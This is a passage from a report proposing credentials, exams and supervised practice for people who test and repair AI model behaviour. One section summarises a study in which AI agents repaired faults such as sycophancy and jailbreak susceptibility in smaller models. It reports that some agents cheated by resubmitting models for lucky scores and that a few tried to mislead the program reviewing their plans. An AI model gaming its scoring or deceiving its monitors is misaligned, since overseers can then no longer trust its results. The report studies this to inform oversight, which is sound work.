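The public-health researchers averaged frequency and criticality instead. With the illustrative ratings above, this would raise isolation's share from 10% to about 18%. But a candidate could still get every isolation question wrong and pass comfortably with an illustrative cut score (the lowest passing score) of 70%. A better solution is to take tasks like isolation out of the total and require candidates to pass them separately. The formula can then allocate the remaining questions.

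A survey can also shorten the list. *Group Health & Wellness Coaching* dropped any competence with an average importance rating below 3.0. This is sensible when a list is too long, but a designer should check the criticality ratings before removing anything, since respondents may rate a task as unimportant only because they have never seen it go wrong.

### A draft list of competences

The eight competences below are meant as a starting point for a panel to debate. They come from the work described so far and from the behaviour analysts' outline, and no survey has tested them. The next part explains the last column.

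| Competence | What a competent person can do | Who needs it in depth |
|---|---|---|
| How models are trained | Explain how data, reward signals and instructions could have produced a behaviour | Someone on the team |
| Experimental design and statistics | Compare a changed model with an unchanged copy and judge whether chance explains the difference | Someone on the team |
| Elicitation | Find inputs that bring out behaviour a model rarely shows | Someone on the team |
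| Diagnosis | Think of rival explanations for a fault and test them against each other | Someone on the team |
| Intervention and its side effects | Change a model or its instructions, then look for damage elsewhere and for the fault's return | Someone on the team |
| Safe test set-up | Establish what a model can reach before a test starts, and stop the test if something goes wrong | Everyone |
| Reporting | Tell a decision-maker what was tested, what was found and how certain it is | Everyone |
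| Ethics | Declare conflicts of interest, protect confidential information and refuse to hide findings | Everyone |

Much of this has a counterpart in the behaviour analysts' outline. Their first measurement task is to define a behaviour so that observers can count it. OpenAI's testers lacked such a definition when they felt that the flattering GPT-4o was slightly off. Behaviour analysts also have to know when to run a component analysis, taking a combined treatment apart to see which elements matter. OpenAI reported no such analysis for GPT-4o. Someone repairing a model also needs the outline's skills in planning for unwanted effects, planning for relapse, and checking "procedural integrity", or whether people carried out the treatment as designed.

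Knowledge of training has no close equivalent in behaviour analysis, because an analyst can't read the data that formed a client's habits or return the client to an earlier state. AI practitioners who borrow the behaviour analysts' outline of competences should therefore expect to rewrite it.

Each competence also includes both knowledge and skill. UK-SBA (2026), the British society for behaviour analysts, requires people to show knowledge and directly observed skill in each area before it considers them fit for independent practice. It contrasts this with schemes based on hours of experience, which may not give people a chance to develop every skill the job requires. The same could happen in AI, where someone could spend all their hours running test sets without ever diagnosing a fault.

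### What a team can share

Few people will be excellent at all eight. The same difficulty arose in auditing AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that do these audits and certify the companies. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) explains that the work takes technical, auditing, ethical and legal skills and knowledge of the client's industry, a mixture "not naturally present in one person".

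The standard addresses this partly through the make-up of audit teams. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a summary of the standard's contents, lists competence requirements for both auditors and technical experts who know AI, and the final draft from ISO (2025) has a separate clause on selecting audit teams and assigning their work. An auditor who can't judge a statistical claim can therefore work with someone who can. Accreditation bodies have begun to apply the standard. In India, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies seeking accreditation, includes the standard's requirements.

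ICAEW's Esther Mallowah warned that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard for all AI audits. It covers only audits against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which focus more on how a company is run than on how a model behaves. Assembling competence across a team is still useful for AI behaviour practitioners, but the division of skills has to be based on the work they do.

In the table, safe set-up, reporting and ethics are individual requirements, while the other competences can be shared across a team. A competence can reasonably be shared if a colleague could catch a mistake before it did any harm. If one team member misreads a confidence interval, for example, the statistician can correct it before the report goes out. But if someone leaves a test environment connected to the internet, a model may have reached other people's systems before anyone looks. Colleagues also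 can't correct the record when someone leaves an awkward result out of her notes, because they never see it.

But sharing only works if people know when they need help. Someone who has never heard of selection effects won't ask the statistician about them. Each practitioner therefore needs a basic grasp of all eight competences, and the certifying body should test for it. It can leave employers to build teams with enough depth, since they choose who works with whom.

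### Levels based on autonomy

Professions commonly separate their levels by how much someone can do without supervision and how much responsibility they take for the results. Knowledge usually increases too, but less than one might expect. In the BACB's system, assistant analysts, the middle grade, work under supervision, while full analysts work independently. Yet the assistant's exam covers 90 tasks in nine subjects, and the full analyst's covers 104 in almost the same nine. Much of the difference between the two grades is in education and responsibility.

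Behaviour analysis has three grades of practitioner. Registered Behavior Technicians need a high-school education and 40 hours of training, and must pass a practical assessment and an exam. BACB's *RBT Test Content Outline (3rd ed.)* (2023) lists 43 tasks for the exam, much of which is about collecting data and carrying out programmes to build or reduce behaviours. Technicians work under close supervision, and BACB's *Registered Behavior Technician Handbook* (2026) makes supervisors responsible for all of the technicians' work. Assistant analysts have a bachelor's degree and may supervise technicians, but need a supervisor themselves. Full analysts have a graduate degree, practise independently and can supervise both lower grades.

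This ladder's main attraction is that it leaves no doubt about who is responsible for a mistake. Its weak point is the lowest level, where 40 hours is very little training and the client's safety depends on how closely the supervisor is watching. Six years after BACB introduced the technician grade, Leaf, Leaf and colleagues (2020) raised concerns about it in *The Importance of Professional Discourse for the Continual Advancement of Practice Standards*.

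The closest existing scheme in AI is the register of Britain's Institute of Science and Technology (IST), which also has three grades. IST's *Guidance and Standards for AI Practitioner Competence and Commitment* (2023) requires a level 3 qualification, roughly the standard of English A-levels, for a Registered AI Technician. A Registered AI Practitioner needs level 5, between A-levels and a full degree, and an Advanced AI Practitioner needs level 7, the level of a master's. Applicants can offer an equivalent, and the institute considers work experience more important than academic background.

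IST's most useful idea is to keep the duty the same but raise the responsibility at each grade. A technician can test a model, a practitioner supervises the testing, and an advanced practitioner takes ultimate responsibility for the project and its results. Technicians who find an ethical problem point it out and may suggest a remedy. Practitioners often fix such problems themselves, and advanced practitioners can stop the work. People at all three grades must know when to ask for help.

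Applicants for the middle grade currently need two to three years of relevant experience. They send IST an extended CV, a report on their competences, a record of the past year's professional development and the names of two referees. Two assessors of the same or a higher grade review the application, and applicants normally hear back within four to six weeks. IST is reviewing the standards for all its grades, so some details may change.

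Being on the IST register would be weak evidence that someone can find a fault in a language model. The register is open to project managers and historians as well as engineers, and its published requirements for the middle grade don't include an exam or observed work. Assessors rely mainly on what applicants and their referees write. The requirements for the top grade also heavily emphasise management, including managing budgets and several teams. A skilled diagnostician who doesn't want to run a department might never reach that grade, even though a laboratory may need her skills.

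The UK Cyber Security Council uses a similar ladder for security professionals, with titles that rise to chartered status.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for work closer to that of AI behaviour practitioners. The programme, its third recommendation, is for independent auditors who would use confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. The paper uses "accreditation" for individuals as well as organisations. The programme would include "tiered certifications", specialty endorsements and ways to hold auditors to account.

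They describe only the foundational tier, however, which would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They don't say what a higher tier would require or what people who reached it could do that others couldn't. They say more about people without accreditation, who could still take part in audits in limited roles such as technical analysis. This would train newcomers and help the field develop its skills. The programme could offer extra training to academics, who already have many of the technical skills. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and their quality controls, and governments could then require accreditation of the firms they hire.

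Comparing these schemes suggests that two general levels are enough for AI behaviour practitioners. The step from supervised to independent work is the one that matters to employers and the public. BACB places this step at its highest grade, and IST at its middle one. IST's grades above that point mostly measure seniority, which employers can judge for themselves. Below it, the limited roles that Brundage and colleagues describe let people start before they have passed anything.

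### Which tasks will stay human

A competence list can also go out of date because AI systems learn to do the tasks on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested this for intervention, which looks like one of the more advanced competences, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round safeguards. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme, and the third is at UC Berkeley.

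The models being repaired were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

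The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect would have closed half the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

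For each of the ten behaviours, the agents found at least one method that worked. By Anthropic's estimate, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison.

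Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The 30 human proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't improve their proposals after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. One of Anthropic's comparisons also overstates the difference. In it, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. By Anthropic's own account, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

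More surprisingly, the 30 runs that started from a human idea performed only about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For repairs of this kind, a practitioner's good idea for a method may soon add little.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The true difference may be larger, because Sonnet 5 had been improving the model on the same kind of conversations used to score it.

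The agents needed a set of tests. When the researchers gave them only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no tests at all, just as OpenAI had none for sycophancy before its April 2025 update. An agent could not have started on that problem until somebody noticed the flattery and decided how to measure it. They also list questions they left open, including whether the repairs survive further training or harm abilities nobody measured, and whether stronger human researchers would have done better.

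Someone also has to check the agents. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. The researchers could catch them partly because the agents described what they were doing in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

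Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans refine the best ones. That seems right for now, although the human share could shrink, since software already runs the simulated conversations and agents may learn to design tests too. People are likely to remain responsible for the result for longer, because a certifying body can withdraw a person's credential but can't discipline a model.

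Where agents can devise repairs, the competence list should put less weight on inventing them and more on defining the fault, choosing tests that would reveal side effects, and checking the agent's work. The survey should ask practitioners which tasks they already hand over to agents. Handing over repairs also creates a problem for training, since a beginner who never repairs a model herself may not learn to recognise a bad repair. Supervisors may have to require trainees to do some cases by hand, even when an agent would be faster.

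### What each level may do

The division below is illustrative. "Alone" means that nobody has to check the work before others rely on it, although an entry holder always has a named supervisor. A practitioner who delegates a task to an AI agent is as responsible for the result as if she had done the task herself, and she may delegate only tasks she is allowed to do.

| Task | Entry credential | Advanced credential |
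|---|---|---|
| Run prepared tests on a released model and record the results | Alone | Alone |
| Stop a test that looks unsafe | Alone | Alone |
| Design new tests for a suspected behaviour | Under supervision | Alone |
| Diagnose the cause of a fault | Under supervision | Alone |
| Repair a test copy of a model and check for side effects | Under supervision | Alone |
| Test an unreleased model | Under supervision, if the laboratory has vetted her | Alone |
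| Sign a report on which others will base a launch decision | Not at all | Alone |
| Supervise entry holders | Not at all | Alone |
| Sign off the isolation of a test in which a model attempts cyberattacks | Not at all | Only with the relevant specialist credential |
| Decide whether to release a model | Not at all | Not at all, because the company must decide |

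## Knowledge and basic skill for the entry credential

A candidate for the entry credential must show that she understands prepared tests and can run them safely, but not that she can diagnose a fault alone.

An illustrative entry credential would consist of a two-hour knowledge exam with 60 questions, a 45-minute observed task and a signed code of conduct. It wouldn't require a degree, a particular course or any work experience. Newcomers would want the credential to help them get a first job, so requiring a year in the occupation first would defeat its purpose.

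### What existing AI credentials require

Most existing AI credentials are about governance. The engineers' association IEEE certifies people in AI ethics through its CertifAIEd programme. The course teaches IEEE's own framework for assessing a system's accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. A non-member who studies alone pays $799 for the course and $649 for the exam and certificate. Applicants need a year's experience of using AI at work, although according to a separate IEEE programme page, a year of project management also qualifies.

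The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers something closer to an entry credential, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists fees and continuing education among the requirements, but no experience or earlier qualification. One of its sample questions asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the correct answer is that people can understand the system's input, output and functioning. Somebody could get this right without ever having used a language model. The real exam also includes case studies, which may be more demanding. ANAB, an American accreditation board, has not accredited the AIGP, according to IAPP's *candidate handbook*.

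ISACA, an association of IT auditors, requires candidates for its Advanced in AI Audit certification (AAIA) to hold its own auditing certificate or one of a list of audit and accountancy designations, according to its page *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists testing techniques as one of seven topics under AI operations, which make up 46% of the exam. The questions are multiple-choice, according to *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification*, a page from the training partner Global Knowledge.

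CertNexus, a certification company, tests more technical knowledge. Its Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner (CAIP) exam covers preparing data, training models and running them in a business. O*NET OnLine lists work experience as a requirement, but CertNexus' *Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner (AIP-210) Exam Blueprint* (2022), last revised in February 2023, sets no prerequisites. It describes the target candidate as having one to three years' exposure to the work, which may explain the discrepancy. CertNexus first issued the blueprint before ChatGPT existed, and the exam objectives don't mention large language models.

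None of these four issuers describes an exam in which candidates have to investigate a working model, but OffSec, a security training company, runs one. Its advanced course, *AI-300*, costs at least $1,749 and leads to a practical exam in attacking AI systems. Candidates have 24 hours for the exam and must submit a report within 24 hours of finishing. The earliest exam date OffSec offered was 15 July 2026.

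| Credential | Needed beforehand | Exam | Main subject | Work on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd | A year's experience and a course | Exam after the course | AI ethics | None described |
| AIGP | Nothing listed | 100 multiple-choice questions in 2¾ hours | Governance and law | None |
| AAIA | An audit or accountancy qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2½ hours | Governance, operations and auditing | None |
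| CAIP | Nothing | 80 scored questions in two hours, mostly multiple-choice | Building and running models | None, though candidates may have to edit pieces of code |
| OSAI+ | Enrolment with OffSec | 24-hour practical exam | Attacking AI systems | Throughout |

A beginner could reasonably take the AIGP to learn the law or the CAIP to learn how people build models, but an employer could not tell from either whether she can test a model. OffSec's exam would probably show that, at least for security, but it is too advanced for an entry credential and barely covers faults, such as flattery, that arise without an attacker.

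### Questions that require reasoning

The knowledge exam should cover the basics of all eight competences, from model training to ethics. Definitions are easy to look up, so most questions should describe a situation and ask what follows from it. The three questions below are examples.

> Last week a model advised a user not to stop his medication without seeing a doctor. This week, after an update, it responded to the same prompt by encouraging him to stop. Has the update made the model more likely to encourage him to stop?

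The update may have changed the model's disposition, but two outputs can't show that it did. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers to this prompt were encouraging and the rest were cautious. Even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of getting a cautious answer and then an encouraging one would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A disposition is a tendency across many answers, so the candidate should propose running the prompt many times on both versions, in several wordings, and comparing the proportions of encouraging answers. She should also check that the system prompt is the same for both.

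> A tester adds "do not flatter the user" to a model's instructions, and the flattery stops. Has she repaired the model?

The change probably lasts only as long as the instruction stays in place, because the instruction doesn't alter the model's weights. The person who added it also doesn't know what else has changed. The model might start to disagree with users who are right, for example, and a good answer would suggest a test for that.

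> A tester asks a chatbot 300 questions about drug doses and gets no dangerous answers. Can she report that it never gives them?

A tester who sees no dangerous answers in 300 questions can't conclude that the model never gives them. If 1% of its answers were dangerous, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Her result is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but at half that rate, a million such questions would produce 5,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also applies only to questions like the ones she asked.

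Written answers to questions like these would reveal more about a candidate's reasoning, but they are expensive to mark. Marking them with a language model would save money, but *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a study of models taking a finance exam, found that AI markers and human experts often gave the same answer different marks. An entry exam can avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are real beginner mistakes. For the first question, one wrong option might be that the update must be responsible because the prompt was identical.

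### The observed task and the code of conduct

The lowest credential in behaviour analysis combines an exam with a practical assessment, and an AI scheme could do the same. For example, the assessor could give the candidate a small language model, 40 prepared questions and a one-page test plan. The candidate would then run the test, record the results and write half a page on the findings.

The assessor has also planted two problems. The plan requires that the model have no internet access, but a connection is open, and the scoring program counts blank answers as correct. A candidate who starts the test without closing the connection fails, however good her report is. If she misses the scoring error, she only loses marks, because at work a supervisor could still catch it.

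The assessor should fill in a checklist of specific actions, such as whether the candidate recorded which version of the model she tested. This leaves less room for personal judgement than an overall rating, but assessors will still disagree sometimes, so a second assessor should mark a sample of recordings. A single 45-minute task can't show how careful someone will be in routine work when nobody is watching, but it can exclude people who don't know how to run a test safely. That is enough for someone who will have a supervisor. Longer practical exams, on models with known faults, can wait until the higher levels.

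The code of conduct covers what the exam and task cannot show. The candidate promises to record every test she runs, including those with awkward results, and to report what she finds. She also agrees to declare conflicts of interest, protect confidential information and say which parts of her work an AI system did. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* similarly requires candidates to agree to a code of professional ethics for certification.

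A signature gives the certifying body clear grounds to discipline someone who hides a result, though it won't make anyone honest. A junior tester can also cite it when a manager asks her to leave a result out.

### Setting the cut score

The certifying body then has to decide how many correct answers are enough. Many exam bodies use the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the average of these estimates across all judges and questions.

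Suppose that an exam has four questions, and the judges' average estimates are 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.45. These numbers are illustrative.

cut score = (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.45) / 4 = 2.60 / 4 = 65%

A barely competent candidate would get an average of 2.6 of the four questions right. On a 60-question exam of the same difficulty, she would need 39 correct answers to pass.

This method adjusts the cut score to the difficulty of the questions. If the examiners replaced the first question with a harder one that the judges rated at 0.40, the total would fall to 2.20 and the cut score to 55%. The standard would be the same, but a candidate would need fewer correct answers to meet it.

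IAPP's *Certification FAQs* describe a similar process, though without naming the method. After a trial and statistical analysis of the exam, a board of experts considers the exam as a whole and each question individually, then decides the minimum number of correct answers needed to pass. IAPP converts the results to a scale from 100 to 500, with 300 as the pass mark, so that scores on slightly easier and harder versions are comparable. CertNexus adjusts the pass mark instead, to 59% on some versions of its exam and 60% on others. AI CERTs' *AICERTs Certification Exam Policies and Procedures* (2024) gives a single pass mark of 62% for the company's certification exams. AI CERTs says it based this figure on psychometric analysis, but exams on different subjects are unlikely to all need the same pass mark.

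The weakness of the Angoff method is that it relies on the judges' imagination. Experts tend to forget what beginners find hard, and in a new occupation few of them will have met many barely competent candidates. The panel should therefore include people who supervise newcomers. It should also make its estimates twice, reviewing a trial group's results on each question between rounds. If the judges still disagree widely about a question, it may be ambiguous, and the examiners should rewrite it.

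### Scores near the line, and resits

The cut score looks exact, but the scores on either side of it aren't. A candidate might do slightly better with different questions or a better night's sleep. The standard error of measurement estimates how much scores vary for such reasons:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the candidates' scores are. If it is 10 points, for example, and the exam's reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 10 × √0.10, or about 3.2 points. If a candidate could take many versions of the exam without learning from them, her average score would be what is called her true score. About two-thirds of her scores would fall within 3.2 points of it, and about 95% within 6.3.

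The exam therefore can't reliably distinguish someone who scores 64 from someone who scores 66, although one fails and the other passes. If the average score were 72 (also illustrative) and scores followed a normal curve, about a fifth of candidates would score within one standard error of the 65% cut.

Doubling the length of the exam would raise its reliability only from 0.90 to about 0.95, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and would reduce the standard error only to about 2.3 points. There is little reason to raise the cut score for safety, because an entry holder who passed by luck will still have a supervisor. If the certifying body reports score bands to employers, it should make them wide enough that a point or two seldom matters.

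Resits correct some of these errors and introduce others. A candidate whose true score is 68, three points above the cut, has about a 17% chance of failing her first attempt but only about a 3% chance of failing twice. One resit is therefore enough for most candidates who failed through bad luck to pass. A candidate whose true score is 62 has a 17% chance of passing at the first attempt. If she takes the exam three times and learns nothing in between, her chance of passing at least once rises to 43%.

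Existing issuers handle resits differently. AI CERTs lets candidates try again at any time if they pay another fee. OffSec imposes waiting periods that depend on how many times someone has failed. IEEE charges $299 for another attempt. IAPP gives a discount and tells candidates what percentage they got right in each part of the exam, so they know what to study.

A good policy would let candidates take the first resit soon and make them wait longer for later ones. A candidate could try again after two weeks, but would have to wait three months before a third attempt (both periods are illustrative). Each attempt should use different questions, or candidates may pass by remembering the old ones. The certifying body should charge no more for a resit than it costs to run, since otherwise it would profit from failing people who were nearly good enough.

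### AI tools in the exam

All these calculations assume that the candidate answers the questions herself. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave IAPP's sample exams to ten language models, without reference material. On the AIGP, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 93.9%, and the worst, a small model from Meta, scored 72.7%. The researchers thought that all ten would probably have passed, though they had to rely on an outside estimate of the pass mark. The sample exams aren't the live exam, but IAPP sells them as a guide to how someone would do on it.

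Models do well on harder exams too. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested six reasoning models on 980 mock questions for the three exams that investment analysts take to become Chartered Financial Analysts. ChatGPT had failed the first two exams in 2023, but all six newer models passed all three, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first.

Another AI model marked the third level's written answers, and Patel and colleagues warn that it may have favoured long ones. But in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, leading models passed a mock third level whether AI or human experts marked it. Ethics was the models' weakest subject. The best models in the study by Patel and colleagues got roughly 17% to 21% of the second level's ethics questions wrong.

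A model that passes an exam can't necessarily do the job, and Witherspoon and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy exams don't cover all the work and judgement the job involves. Such exams can still be useful for assessing people. The American doctors with high exam scores had patients who were less likely to die, presumably because people who know more medicine tend to be better at other parts of the work. A high score doesn't imply the same about a language model, or about a candidate who copied her answers from one.

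Examining bodies have responded mainly by trying to keep AI out. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has announced that it will withdraw remotely supervised exams, according to FE News' *Exam Integrity Under Growing Pressure as AI Changes Cheating Risks*. That article also promotes a company's exam-supervision software, but TecnoAndroid's *Regno Unito* also reports the decision, and that online exams will be allowed only in exceptional cases. Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2026 that teachers and assessors still detect little of the AI use in assessed work.

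UA.News' *England's regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI* reports that the Office for Students, England's university regulator, wants more in-person written exams and more oral exams. The regulator also suggests assignments in which students criticise or edit AI-written material. Several AI certifiers still let people take exams at home. IAPP does so even though it calls the home "inherently less-secure". It forbids external monitors and whispering, and revokes the exam of anyone who leaves the webcam's view outside a scheduled break. ISACA also allows remote exams, except for residents of India, mainland China and Hong Kong.

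OffSec takes the opposite approach in its AI Red Teamer exam. It "strongly" encourages candidates to use AI chatbots, which most of its exams forbid, because using AI well is part of what it wants to assess. This makes sense for people who will have the same tools at work. The danger is that a passing report might reflect the chatbot's skill more than the candidate's, and this danger grows as chatbots improve.

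For the entry credential, the best choice is to ban AI in the knowledge exam and allow it in the observed task. A practitioner who knows nothing without her chatbot can't tell when it is wrong, so the certifying body needs to test her unaided knowledge in person. The burden on candidates is real but manageable, since IAPP already offers its exams at more than 6,000 test centres. ACCA seems to be moving towards a similar combination. It is moving exams out of people's homes and redesigning its qualification for 2027, and its president, Melanie Proffitt, said in Vietnam Investment Review's *Preparing professionals for a new business environment* that accountants must be able to question what AI tools produce.

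The observed task could test that ability directly. The assessor might give the candidate an AI-written summary claiming that a new model is clearly safer because it refused 38 of 40 harmful requests, while the old one refused 36. A difference that small could easily be chance, and she should correct the claim before it goes into her report. The examiners should provide the AI tool, so that nobody gains an advantage by paying for a better one, and record how she uses it.

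Examiners should also give the whole task to the AI tool alone before each round of exams. If the tool passes, the task no longer tests whether a candidate can do the work, and the examiners need to write a harder one.

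## Supervised practice for the advanced credential

The advanced credential lets its holder work without a supervisor, so the certifying body needs to know how she handles real cases over many months.

Hours of practice are the easiest thing to count, but a tester can spend them all running the same test set. She may even get worse if she keeps making a mistake that nobody points out.

A supervisor can correct such mistakes. If a candidate stops investigating as soon as she finds one cause that fits, for example, the supervisor can make her look for another. At the end, the supervisor signs a statement that the candidate is ready to work alone, so the certifying body knows whom to question if that turns out to be wrong.

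### How behaviour analysts do it

BACB's *BCBA Handbook* (2026) still sets its fieldwork requirement in hours. Most candidates for the board's main credential must complete either 2,000 hours, with a supervisor present for 5% of them, or 1,500 hours, with a supervisor present for 10%. The 10% requirement falls to 7.5% in January 2027.

BACB has added rules to stop trainees from filling their hours with easy work. At least 60% of the total must go on tasks that full analysts do, such as assessing clients and writing programmes, which limits the time a trainee can spend delivering treatment. A month's hours count only if a supervisor observes the trainee with a client during that month. But from 2027, a trainee on the longer route may log up to 160 hours in a month, and a supervisor has to watch her with clients for only one of them.

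The *UKBA(cert) Manual* (2026) from UK-SBA, BACB's British counterpart, requires a master's degree, approved coursework and a competence log, but no exam or fixed number of hours. The log's template has 85 items of knowledge and skill. The supervisor signs and dates each item and notes the evidence, such as a graph, meeting minutes or an observed session. Some skills always require direct observation with a client. A final attestation form records what each supervisor signed off.

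Supervisors may sign off no more than 5% of the 85 items in a month, which UK-SBA rounds to four. At that pace the log takes at least 22 months, so the scheme has a minimum length even though it deliberately avoids counting hours. The limit seems sensible because it stops a lenient supervisor from signing off the whole log at once.

The British scheme relies heavily on the supervisor, however. UK-SBA leaves the items loosely defined so that supervisors can fit them to different workplaces. Candidates also write two case studies, but UK-SBA checks only that they are complete and signed. An AI scheme could copy the log, but somebody other than the supervisor should judge the case studies.

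An advanced credential for AI would need to include training in supervising others, as Ontario's regulator does for behaviour analysts. In CPBAO's *Supervised Practice Behaviour Analyst*, trainees spend part of their supervised year overseeing other people's work jointly with their own supervisor. They must also acknowledge that a supervisor can't assign a task she isn't competent to do herself.

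### Granting trust one task at a time

Medicine has moved towards judging trainees on "entrustable professional activities". Each is a unit of work, such as operating on an inflamed appendix, that a supervisor can observe and eventually trust the trainee to do. It usually draws on several competences. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* describes a typical progression. The trainee first shadows someone, then does the task under direct supervision, then does it with a supervisor available if needed, and finally supervises others.

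Supervisors make small entrustment decisions every day when they choose whether to leave a trainee alone with a patient. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) likens a formal decision to a licence for one activity and explains that a team typically makes it after many observations.

The American Board of Surgery introduced these assessments for general surgeons in July 2023, and they now cover 18 activities. Before that, it relied on case logs, test results and assurances from programme directors, which its *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* calls "surrogate measures of competence". According to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025), hospitals began preparing early for requirements that will apply to candidates in 2028.

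The first two years of data suggest that readiness varies by task. In *The Path to Independence*, Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) examined 186,242 ratings of 9,966 trainee surgeons. For operations on soft-tissue infections, more than half of the trainees had an average rating of "indirect supervision" or better by their second year. For appendicitis and gallbladder disease, this happened in the third year, and for colon disease and inguinal hernias, in the fourth. The ratings may partly reflect what surgeons expect of a third-year trainee, but a single date for independence would probably still come too late for some operations or too early for others.

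The same approach would suit AI behaviour practitioners. A candidate may be able to design good tests before she can diagnose a fault. Her supervisor could then stop sitting in on test design and check only the finished tests, while still working through each diagnosis with her. She would get the credential once she no longer needed help with any of the tasks it covers.

### Does supervision make people better?

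The evidence for these methods is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies and rated their quality as modest. Only 57 made the effects of introducing the activities a main focus, and only ten of the 478 were randomised trials.

Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, followed 398 medical students through an eight-week hospital placement. Supervisors rated the students on 13 activities, and the ratings rose significantly for eight of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of supervision from that of practice. Supervisors may also have rated more generously as they got to know the students. Some of the gains were less than one point on a five-point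 scale.

The randomised trial described earlier, in which training and peer review improved food inspectors' work, is more relevant. Peer review resembles supervision, and inspecting a kitchen is a bit like inspecting a model, but the evidence is still indirect.

Supervisors are also inconsistent judges. Kleijer and colleagues report that differences between assessors often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between learners, and that training assessors reduces the problem only somewhat. In a study by Lister and colleagues, students needed five ratings, each from a different person, to reach a reliability of 0.80 on one activity, taking a patient's history and examining the patient. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rating would have a reliability of only about 0.44. In other studies they cite, the number of ratings needed ranged from three to more than 560, so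 an AI scheme would have to measure how many its own assessments need.

Supervisors' ratings of the American hospital doctors described earlier did not predict how the doctors' patients fared, which is another reason for caution. Supervision may therefore be more useful for teaching candidates and catching their mistakes than for measuring how good they are. The advanced credential should require both supervision and a practical exam marked by people who have never met the candidate.

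### The procedure, from plan to attestation

The procedure below is a proposal that combines parts of these schemes, and its numbers are illustrative.

The candidate and supervisor first sign a plan listing the competences the candidate still has to show, the cases in which she is likely to show them, and the tasks the supervisor will observe. BACB says such a contract should state the objective and measurable circumstances in which the supervisor will refuse to sign off. In AI work, one such circumstance might be that the candidate left a test run out of a report.

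She then logs every case when she starts it, so that she can't log only the successful ones afterwards. Each entry records the model version, the question, all the runs (including abandoned ones), and any work she gave to an AI agent.

The supervisor watches the candidate do a few set tasks from start to finish, because a supervisor can learn little from a finished report about how the candidate did them. The tasks should include isolating a test environment, running a new test for the first time and explaining a result to somebody who has to act on it.

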